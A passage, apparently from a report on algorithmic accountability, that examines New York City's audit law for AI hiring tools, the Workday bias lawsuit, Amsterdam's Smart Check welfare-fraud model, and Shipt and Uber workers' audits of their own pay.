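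Some employers stopped using the tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefit depends on how fairly human recruiters treat them, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

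### Why a missing report proves nothing

Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance a few months after enforcement began. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of 511, built mainly from firms that had hired recent graduates of Cornell University. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether they had missed anything, which turned up two more reports.

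| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but an employer might have no report on its website for any of these reasons:

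- It does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is not covered.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the audit.
- It has had an audit and chosen not to publish it.
- It has put the report somewhere hard to find.

An outsider may also find no notice because employers can send notices by email or post. The outsider therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

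What the students saw is consistent with very different compliance rates, assuming the law covered all 18 employers that published a report. If 300 of the other 373 had no covered tool, 91 employers had a duty to publish and about 20% of them did so. If 370 had no covered tool, only 21 had the duty and about 86% met it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

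Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors had told Groves and colleagues in interviews that many tools on the market, possibly most, would fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and it did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

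Selective publication is probably not the whole explanation, because some employers did publish poor results. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled a year later, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53%. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, which suggests that some employers stopped complying or hid their reports better.

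Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained its figures well enough to help applicants who found it decide whether to apply. Even a clear report would not have shown how the employer's human reviewers treat the same groups, which is the comparison an applicant needs most.

### What the auditors ran into

In the second half of 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits. Most liked the law's purpose but thought the law worked badly. Their most practical complaint was that the law makes the employer responsible for the audit, while the software vendor often holds the data and has no duty to hand it over. One auditor had to press the vendor hard for data and described it as the only adversary in the process. Others said that nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access.

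Some employers did not record race or sex and believed that this made bias impossible. One with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, as is roughly true of the American population. Auditors sometimes guessed race or sex from applicants' names, although the city's rules prohibit inferred data. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

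The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to fix the problems, and some certified audits that others had done. A few thought that giving advice compromised an auditor's independence, and pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others said they could not do a decent audit without first helping the client sort out its data. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, although DCWP states that an employee of the company is not independent.

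Several auditors did see benefits. They said clients had started to write down which AI systems they used and to discuss whether those systems were fair. These are auditors' opinions of their own services, and the study did not measure any effect on hiring.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement up to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the firm would benefit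 from stricter enforcement.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). State auditors examined the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the auditors who did them, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. The state auditors did not establish that all 17 were actual violations. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison does not cover employers that had published none.

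The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. In June 2025 Mayuga told the council that the number was not significant. The state auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and most of their test complaints never reached the department. Operators often sent the callers to other agencies, and told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of how many employers comply. Applicants also cannot easily complain about a tool if nobody has told them the employer uses one.

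Wright and colleagues believed that the law did not allow the department to act without a complaint. The Comptroller's office concluded that the department did have this power but rarely used it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, yearly monitoring of audits and more technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the potential violations the state auditors had found. The promised changes should therefore help applicants who already know that something is wrong, but will do much less about employers that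 disclose nothing.

Employment lawyers were still citing the Comptroller's criticisms in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) pointed to the "significant enforcement gaps" in a review of the rules that employers face. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

### Why a lawyer may advise silence

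An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives evidence to people who might sue it. Under federal law, an applicant can challenge a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The New York audit uses the same arithmetic as an investigation of such a claim. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered a safe harbor to employers that publish these audits. An employer can be sued even if its ratio is above 0.8.

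Suppose a lawyer estimates that publishing a ratio of 0.67 would raise the chance of a $5 million discrimination claim by two percentage points. The expected cost of publishing is then $100,000. If the employer doesn't publish, it can be fined at most $1,500 a day for one continuing violation, or $547,500 a year. Publishing is cheaper only if the chance of that maximum fine is above 18%, and judging by the city's record so far, the chance seems much lower.

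Wright and colleagues argue that discrimination cases can cost far more than the fines, but this depends on the size of the claim. Their example, a $365,000 settlement by the company iTutorGroup, is less than a full year of maximum fines. Their stronger argument is that employers had little reason to expect any fine at all.

A lawyer can also suggest a middle course, in which the employer has its software tested privately through its lawyers and hopes that attorney-client privilege will keep the results out of court. If the results are good, the employer commissions the official audit. Otherwise, it can change the tool, stop using it, or reduce the weight of the score until the law no longer applies. Applicants benefit if the employer changes the tool, and possibly if it stops using it. Reducing the score's weight leaves the same tool in use and removes the employer's duty to tell anyone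 about it.

Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, which would give the audit some consequences. On its own, it would also give employers with poor results another reason to hide them. It would work better alongside Gerchick and colleagues' proposal that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency for publication in one place. The agency would then at least notice when an employer that had sent an audit one year didn't send one the next.

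### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit and places no duty on the vendor. A federal lawsuit in California may help settle whether a vendor can itself be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. He alleges its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

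Workday does not employ the people it screens, so the court first had to decide whether anti-discrimination law could apply to it. The court let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' "agent". According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that employers had given Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. Mobley still has to prove the claim.

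On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide age claim for applicants aged 40 or over, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. More than 15,000 people have since joined. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from unintentional discrimination, according to HR Dive. By July it was seeking permission to appeal that question before the case ended, as Mealey's *Workday* (2026) reported.

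The plaintiffs now also want to represent everyone affected by the alleged race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer turns on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. On that view, a court would have to examine the decisions job by job, which few applicants could afford.

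Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people. This may be true, but applicants would have trouble finding out. New York City requires employers to tell applicants about a tool only if the law covers it, and most of the country's job seekers live elsewhere. One of the disputed features, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters, a use the city's law probably wouldn't cover.

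Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. People who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected, whichever software the employer used. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants, by age, with and without the feature. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages, and their expert did not analyse the data. A New York bias audit would not have supplied the ages, because it covers only race and sex.

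If Workday wins on this point, applicants will have to sue employers, many of which cannot see how the software works. If it loses, vendors will have a reason to test their tools even if no city requires it, but also a reason to keep the results private. Judge Rita Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. The hearing concerns who may sue together, so who is legally responsible for the software's decisions could remain unsettled for some time afterwards.

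## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the people it scored

New York's law entitles some job applicants to a notice and a published ratio, but it gives them no say in whether an employer should use the tool. Amsterdam consulted an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates about Smart Check, a model the city developed from 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. The council advised the city to stop. The city continued for another 20 months, then stopped because the model had failed the city's own tests.

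Three news organisations, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, investigated the project with the city's cooperation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the full story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the statistics. The city handed over its code and several versions of the model, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. So the journalists wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although the differences did not change the main findings.

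### A model designed to be fair

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the payment may be delayed during the investigation. According to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

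The city wanted a model to do the first check, so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that this would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It also had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

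Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of algorithm that lets people see how each piece of information affects a score. It considered 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes, which can correlate with ethnic background. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

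The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its staff had used some personal judgement when labelling cases "investigation-worthy", so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data is likely to flag far too many people.

The team also had to choose a measure of fairness. It chose the false positive share, which is the percentage of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. If the model wrongly flags 14 of every 100 Dutch applicants, it should also wrongly flag 14 of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality. The city reasoned that the harm comes from needless investigations, so these should be equally common in every group.

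### What the Participation Council objected to

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project, but the Participation Council did not approve it. The council had up to 15 members. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that created it, reserved at least a third of the seats for individual welfare clients, and organisations representing clients filled the rest.

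The Council could give advice on any part of welfare policy, whether or not the city had asked. The mayor and aldermen, who run the city, had to expressly consider its advice but did not have to follow it. Under the ordinance, the city was also supposed to let the Council advise at an early stage. City staff first presented Smart Check to the Council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after they had begun designing the model.

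In March 2022, after two more meetings, the Council advised the city to abandon the project. The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections:

- Treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of possible fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

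The team could address the first objection by changing the model, so it removed age, reduced the number of variables and took more care with personal data. These changes didn't answer the second objection, that the city should not run every applicant through a risk model to find the few who cheat. The Council put fraud at about 3% of applications. Smart Check was also meant to detect serious mistakes, so its target group was somewhat larger, but most of the people it scored would still have given a caseworker no cause for suspicion.

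The third objection also remained. Elected city councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start a live pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported the project, because its members were too afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but the Council's written reasons did not depend on that fear.

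### The first bias test and the correction

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

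The team also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that they had the opposite tendency, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. New York's law does not require such a comparison for human recruiters.

To correct the model, the team used reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, the team gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for applicants whose cases had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between suspicious applications and the traits that non-Western applicants shared.

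After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The team did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for nearly two years, was not persuaded. He warned that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. These smaller groups would be harder to test because they would contain fewer people.

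### Why fixing one disparity produced another

The first two columns of figures below show how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports. The last column shows a hypothetical correction in which the model stops flagging 80 borderline cases per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, half of which deserved investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch after the made-up correction |
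|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | 45.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 30.4% |

After the correction, the model wrongly flags 13.7% of applicants in each group, which meets the city's goal. But among applicants who did not deserve investigation, it still flags 34% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. The published rates imply that officials judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data to deserve investigation, against 47% of the Dutch. The non-Dutch group therefore has proportionally fewer people who could be wrongly flagged, so the same 13.7% makes up a larger fraction of them.

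The gap in the bottom row also grows, from about six percentage points to nine. A flagged Dutch person is now even more likely than a flagged non-Dutch person to have done nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports found that the city's actual correction also widened this gap substantially.

A model that made fewer mistakes could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it argues that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. But if two groups differ in how many people deserve investigation, no model that wrongly flags anyone can produce equal figures in all four rows.

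The original model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the corrective reweighting widened the difference. Because the model did not use nationality, retraining could change only how it treated characteristics such as assets and addresses. Those changes affected everyone with those characteristics, including parents. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

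### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the cases that deserved attention. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, so both gaps had reversed since the first test.

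Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed the excess of flags by raising the 0.56 threshold. It found no simple explanation for the reversal, though chance could account for some of it. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a difference of about 22%. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would appear in roughly one pilot out of six. A small pilot can therefore show an apparent bias without providing enough data to tell whether it is real.

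The city gives a more favourable account. It says that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot. The city therefore had no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's.

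De Zwart recommended in early November 2023 that the city end the project. Some staff wanted about another year to improve the model. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. He told councillors afterwards that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The council accepted his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

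### Auditing a system and questioning its purpose

People argued about three different questions during the project:

- Is the model accurate?
- Is it fair by the chosen measure?
- Should the city use such a model at all?

An auditor can answer the first two questions with data, once somebody has set the criteria. The third depends on how much intrusion people should have to accept when they ask for help, and making the model more accurate wouldn't settle that. Even if Smart Check had made no mistakes, the Participation Council could still have objected to the city scoring every applicant to find a few.

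The city's discussion of proportionality shows how easily the third question can turn into the first. In its register entry, the city argued that the model was proportionate because better predictions would mean fewer needless investigations. The Council had objected that collecting and analysing the data at all was disproportionate. An audit of the city's claim would have measured accuracy without addressing the Council's objection.

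Impact assessments leave more room for the third question. Amsterdam completed several, including one on human rights. But an organisation that assesses its own project usually wants the project already, as Amsterdam did. A better criterion might require an elected body to vote on a system's purpose after hearing from the people affected. An auditor could check that the vote took place without judging whether the politicians were right.

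There is also a good argument for judging the system by its results. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) wrote that a system like this should be judged by whether it does better than the existing procedure, and suggested compensating the people it wrongly classifies. He was discussing what to do "given that this AI system is being implemented at all", so he took the third question as settled. But his comparison matters to that question too, because the alternative to Smart Check was caseworkers who also made biased decisions.

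For the same reason, bias alone is a weak ground for rejecting such systems. Amnesty International (2023) argued that it is practically impossible to develop algorithms free of bias or discrimination. The same is probably true of caseworkers. Opponents need a further reason, such as the algorithm's reach or the difficulty of challenging its output. Henk Kroon, who assists benefit recipients in Amsterdam, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls".

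De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the constant demand for paperwork. No audit of Smart Check would have compared it with these other uses of the city's money.

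### The officials' case that the process worked

The city can reasonably argue that it did what a responsible government should do. It tested the model before using it on real cases, listed it in a public register, gave outsiders unusual access and ended the project after a limited pilot. De Koning said the aim had been to "see if it was going to work", rather than to make it work no matter what. Half a million euros is also little compared with the cost of another benefits scandal.

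The city says citizen participation played a "crucial role" in developing the model. It attributes the end of the project to the elected city council, whose concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. The Participation Council's advice improved the model, but the order of events suggests that it did not stop the project. The city went ahead after the Participation Council objected in March 2022, and again after the first bias test, because it believed it had corrected the problem. If the pilot had produced equal error rates and fewer investigations, the city would probably have kept the model, even though the Participation Council's objections would have been just as strong.

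Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by stopping it the city had chosen to return to a process with biases of its own. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the Council had always thought so. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers.

### Who can speak for 35,000 people

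Amsterdam at least consulted the people affected, which few respondents in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues had documented doing. Dutch law requires cities to consult welfare clients, but the National Ombudsman found in 2023 that several municipalities had no client council, and that existing councils often met obstacles and were seldom known to the people they represented (article reprinted by MBR, 2023, an advisory body in Ridderkerk).

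Finding people who can legitimately represent Amsterdam's welfare recipients is hard. The city had around 35,000 of them at the end of 2024, and no council of 15 could cover all their circumstances. Smart Check also scored new applicants, some of whom had probably never dealt with a client organisation. Reserving seats for individuals brings in direct experience, while organisations can consult more people and keep records of what the city promised. The Participation Council had both kinds of member, which seems a sensible compromise.

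Members of such councils also do much of the work for little money. The 2015 ordinance gave them a capped, flat expense allowance and a budget for training and other work. It also had to include a guarantee that membership would not harm their own dealings with the welfare department, since they were criticising the office that paid their benefits. Deloitte, which faced no such risk, received €35,000 for its contract.

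Technical language makes client council members more dependent on officials. The city acknowledged that its team had found it hard to explain the model and its variables clearly. Even a council that understands the explanation may be unable to check it without its own analyst. Members also cannot look through other people's applications, which are confidential. City staff ran the journalists' tests for them and returned only totals. The same arrangement would protect privacy just as well for a client council, but someone would have to pay for the expertise.

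The timing favours the city too. It had two years to develop its case, while the ordinance gave the Participation Council four weeks to answer a request for advice, with one four-week extension, and excluded late advice from the decision. Members can also run out of energy. The Council stopped engaging with Smart Check after six months. In Groningen, the *Jaarverslag 2024* (annual report) of the city's client council, the Cliëntenraad Werk en Inkomen, records that the client council had too few members to attend two of four regional meetings.

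Officials can also count a consultation as support even though the participants said no. In its list of examples of citizen participation, Openresearch.amsterdam credits the Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but leaves out that the Council wanted the project stopped, which the city's longer account does include. More often, officials skip participation. Het Parool reported that Amsterdam's officials had chosen not to involve residents in 261 of 414 proposals, often giving "not applicable" as the reason. The city's court of audit said officials may leave residents out but should explain why.

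In January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) says an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check, and nothing suggests the city was punishing the Council for its advice. For the next year the city consulted client organisations without a formal council.

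Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for the Advisory Council that replaces the Participation Council. The new council has six weeks to answer requests instead of four, and the city must explain policy questions to its members and help them write their advice. This should reduce their workload, but officials may then both explain a project to the members and draft their criticism of it. The city selected the first members and appoints the chair. Members of the old council cannot join, which gives other people a turn but excludes everyone who dealt with Smart Check as a member.

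Since October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) has guaranteed clients and their organisations only six of the new council's twelve seats. The council's advice is still not binding. Some delivery and ride-hailing workers have instead gathered the evidence themselves.

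## Delivery and ride-hailing workers who audited their own pay

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check, but it had no data to test the model with. Workers for two app-based companies were better placed, because each worker could get a record of their own pay. In 2020, grocery delivery workers for the American company Shipt pooled screenshots of their pay. A few years later, Uber drivers in the United Kingdom pooled records that data protection law entitled them to see. Neither company commissioned the work or had any say over its scope.

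### The Shipt shoppers' screenshots

Shipt, which is owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its shoppers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods, so a $50 order earned $8.75 before tips. In early 2020, the company began moving shoppers to a new pay algorithm, which the shoppers called V2, without disclosing the formula. Shipt said V2 would pay more fairly for effort, but many shoppers thought it paid them less.

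The app let shoppers view their past orders but not export them, so organisers asked for screenshots and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes a faster method. Dana Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, worked with the organisers and the non-profit Coworker.org to build a text-message service that read the screenshots automatically. The organisers preferred texting to a website because many gig workers do not own a desktop computer. They recruited shoppers through social media and online forums. Anyone who sent in at least ten orders could text "PAY" to learn what they would have earned under the old formula.

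By October 2020, 201 shoppers had sent in 5,684 orders. The software sometimes misread amounts, such as reading $16 as $6, so the researchers removed orders that were unusually large or whose figures did not add up. They also removed shoppers with fewer than ten orders, which left 5,271 orders from 140 shoppers.

Because Shipt had published its old formula, the researchers could calculate what each V2 order would have paid under it. Comparing two payments for the same order is more reliable than comparing a shopper's pay in spring and autumn, when the orders might have been different. V2 paid the average shopper $0.57 more per order, but about 41% of shoppers earned less than they would have under the old formula, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose every week, so a run of bad orders probably doesn't explain their losses.

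Coworker.org released early results in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020). These covered 213 shoppers, and those whose pay had fallen were earning 11% less per order on average. In Gizmodo's *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*, Shipt's chief communications officer, Molly Snyder, said that V2 took better account of factors such as driving time and the number of products, and that shoppers saw a guaranteed minimum before accepting an order. The company also said that average base pay had remained "consistent overall". The shoppers' data did not contradict this, since the average had gone up slightly.

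### How an average can hide a pay cut

Suppose ten shoppers complete the same number of orders, and each earns an average of $12 per order. The company then changes its formula.

| Shoppers | Old pay per order | New pay per order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | $12.00 | $10.50 | −$1.50 |
| Four | $12.00 | $14.25 | +$2.25 |
| Average of all ten | $12.00 | $12.00 | $0 |

The company can truthfully announce that average pay has not changed, although most of the shoppers have lost 12.5%.

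One of the six would have trouble noticing the change. In the Shipt data, pay typically varied by about $5 from order to order, largely because customers bought different amounts. If a shopper compared 30 orders from before the change with 30 from after it, average pay would be at least $1.50 lower by chance about one time in eight, even if the formula had stayed the same. Applying the old formula to every receipt would be a better test, but the shopper would still need other people's receipts to find out whether the company had cut everyone's pay or only some people's.

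### Uber drivers' data requests

Uber drivers could not do this calculation even for themselves. In Britain, Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately, partly based on factors Uber does not disclose. Uber also stopped showing drivers the passenger's fare and barred them from asking passengers about it.

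Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, recovered the missing fares through data subject access requests. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU and the UK can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Companies have sued outside investigators who collected data without permission, but drivers have a legal right to request their own records.

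Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, recruited the drivers, who authorised it to request their data from Uber. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files per driver. Researchers from the University of Oxford worked in the organisation's office to decipher the files, and checked their interpretations with drivers. They wrote software to remove names and other identifying details before analysing the data. The files did not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time. They could not calculate Uber's share for the year before dynamic pricing, because from February 2022 the files no longer gave the fare the passenger paid.

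The researchers also held a workshop with 15 drivers, whose concerns shaped the audit's questions. The final dataset covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, not counting that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
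| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's income per driver-hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The hourly pay figures compare the years immediately before and after the change. They are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct drivers' costs such as fuel. The last row compares longer periods, and Binns and colleagues do not mention adjusting it for inflation, so inflation could account for part of the 38% rise.

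Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell about 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. Uber's average share of the fare can hide such losses. It stayed at 25% because Uber took much more than that on some trips, especially expensive ones, and lost money on others. Only 46% of drivers still kept an average of 75% or more of the fare.

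The researchers also concluded that pay had become less predictable. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 was useless for predicting pay in 2023. But a model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay about as well as similar models did in most earlier years. Dynamic pricing clearly made drivers' old experience less useful, but the evidence that it made pay permanently unpredictable is much weaker.

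TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that Uber did not recognise the figures and said British drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same months of 2024. That total could rise while hourly pay fell, if more people drove or drivers worked longer hours. Uber also said it gave drivers a weekly summary of how it had divided their fares. The summary does not show the division for each trip, so it would not reveal that Uber takes more from expensive trips.

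### Questions a hired auditor might not ask

The drivers' biggest contribution may have been to challenge the definition of working time. Uber counts the time from when a driver accepts a job until the passenger gets out. A British employment tribunal also counted the time when a driver is logged in and available, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Between 2020 and 2024, average pay was £29.46 an hour under Uber's definition and £15.98 under the tribunal's, a figure that drivers at the workshop called "the real line". An auditor who accepted Uber's definition could calculate everything correctly and still report almost twice the hourly pay that drivers experienced.

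The drivers cared about waiting time because they bear its cost. One said it cost Uber nothing to have every driver on the road, however little work there was. Binns and colleagues found that in most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for jobs than carrying passengers.

A standard bias audit would probably also have missed the pay cuts. New York's law requires auditors to compare results by sex and ethnicity, but the Shipt shoppers who lost money did not belong to any group that the researchers could identify. A hired auditor could compare each worker's pay before and after a change, but only if the company included that comparison in the audit. The company has little reason to pay for evidence that workers could use to demand higher wages.

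### What the workers' data cannot show

Both samples were self-selected and small compared with the workforces, which were about 200,000 workers at Shipt and 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain. People who suspect a pay cut are probably more likely to take part. Suppose 200 of 1,000 shoppers had lost pay, and 30% of them sent in screenshots, compared with 10% of the others. The sample would contain 60 people who had lost pay and 80 who had not, so the audit would find that 43% had lost pay when the true share was 20%. The Shipt audit therefore proves that V2 paid some people less, but it can't establish that two fifths of the workforce lost pay.

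Another weakness of the Uber audit is that it compares different periods, and passenger demand and the number of drivers may also have changed between them. Drivers complained that Uber had recruited too many people. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay. The changes in Uber's share of each fare are easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, since the share had previously been fixed.

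Neither group could see the pay formula, so neither audit could explain which workers lost pay and why. Calacci and Pentland found no connection between a shopper's change in pay and the state where they worked, and had collected no other personal details to test. The Uber drivers who lost pay had similar hours and experience to those who gained. They tended to accept slightly fewer of the jobs they were offered, which might explain part of the difference.

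The organisers also wanted a particular result. Shipt shoppers were campaigning for the old pay formula, and Worker Info Exchange campaigns against dynamic pricing. Their conflict of interest is the opposite of the one auditors have when the company pays them. That is a good reason to check their work, which the Oxford researchers made easier by publishing their code and data. Uber could settle much of the dispute by releasing figures for all its drivers, but it has no duty to respond to an audit it did not commission.

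### Risks and work for the people taking part

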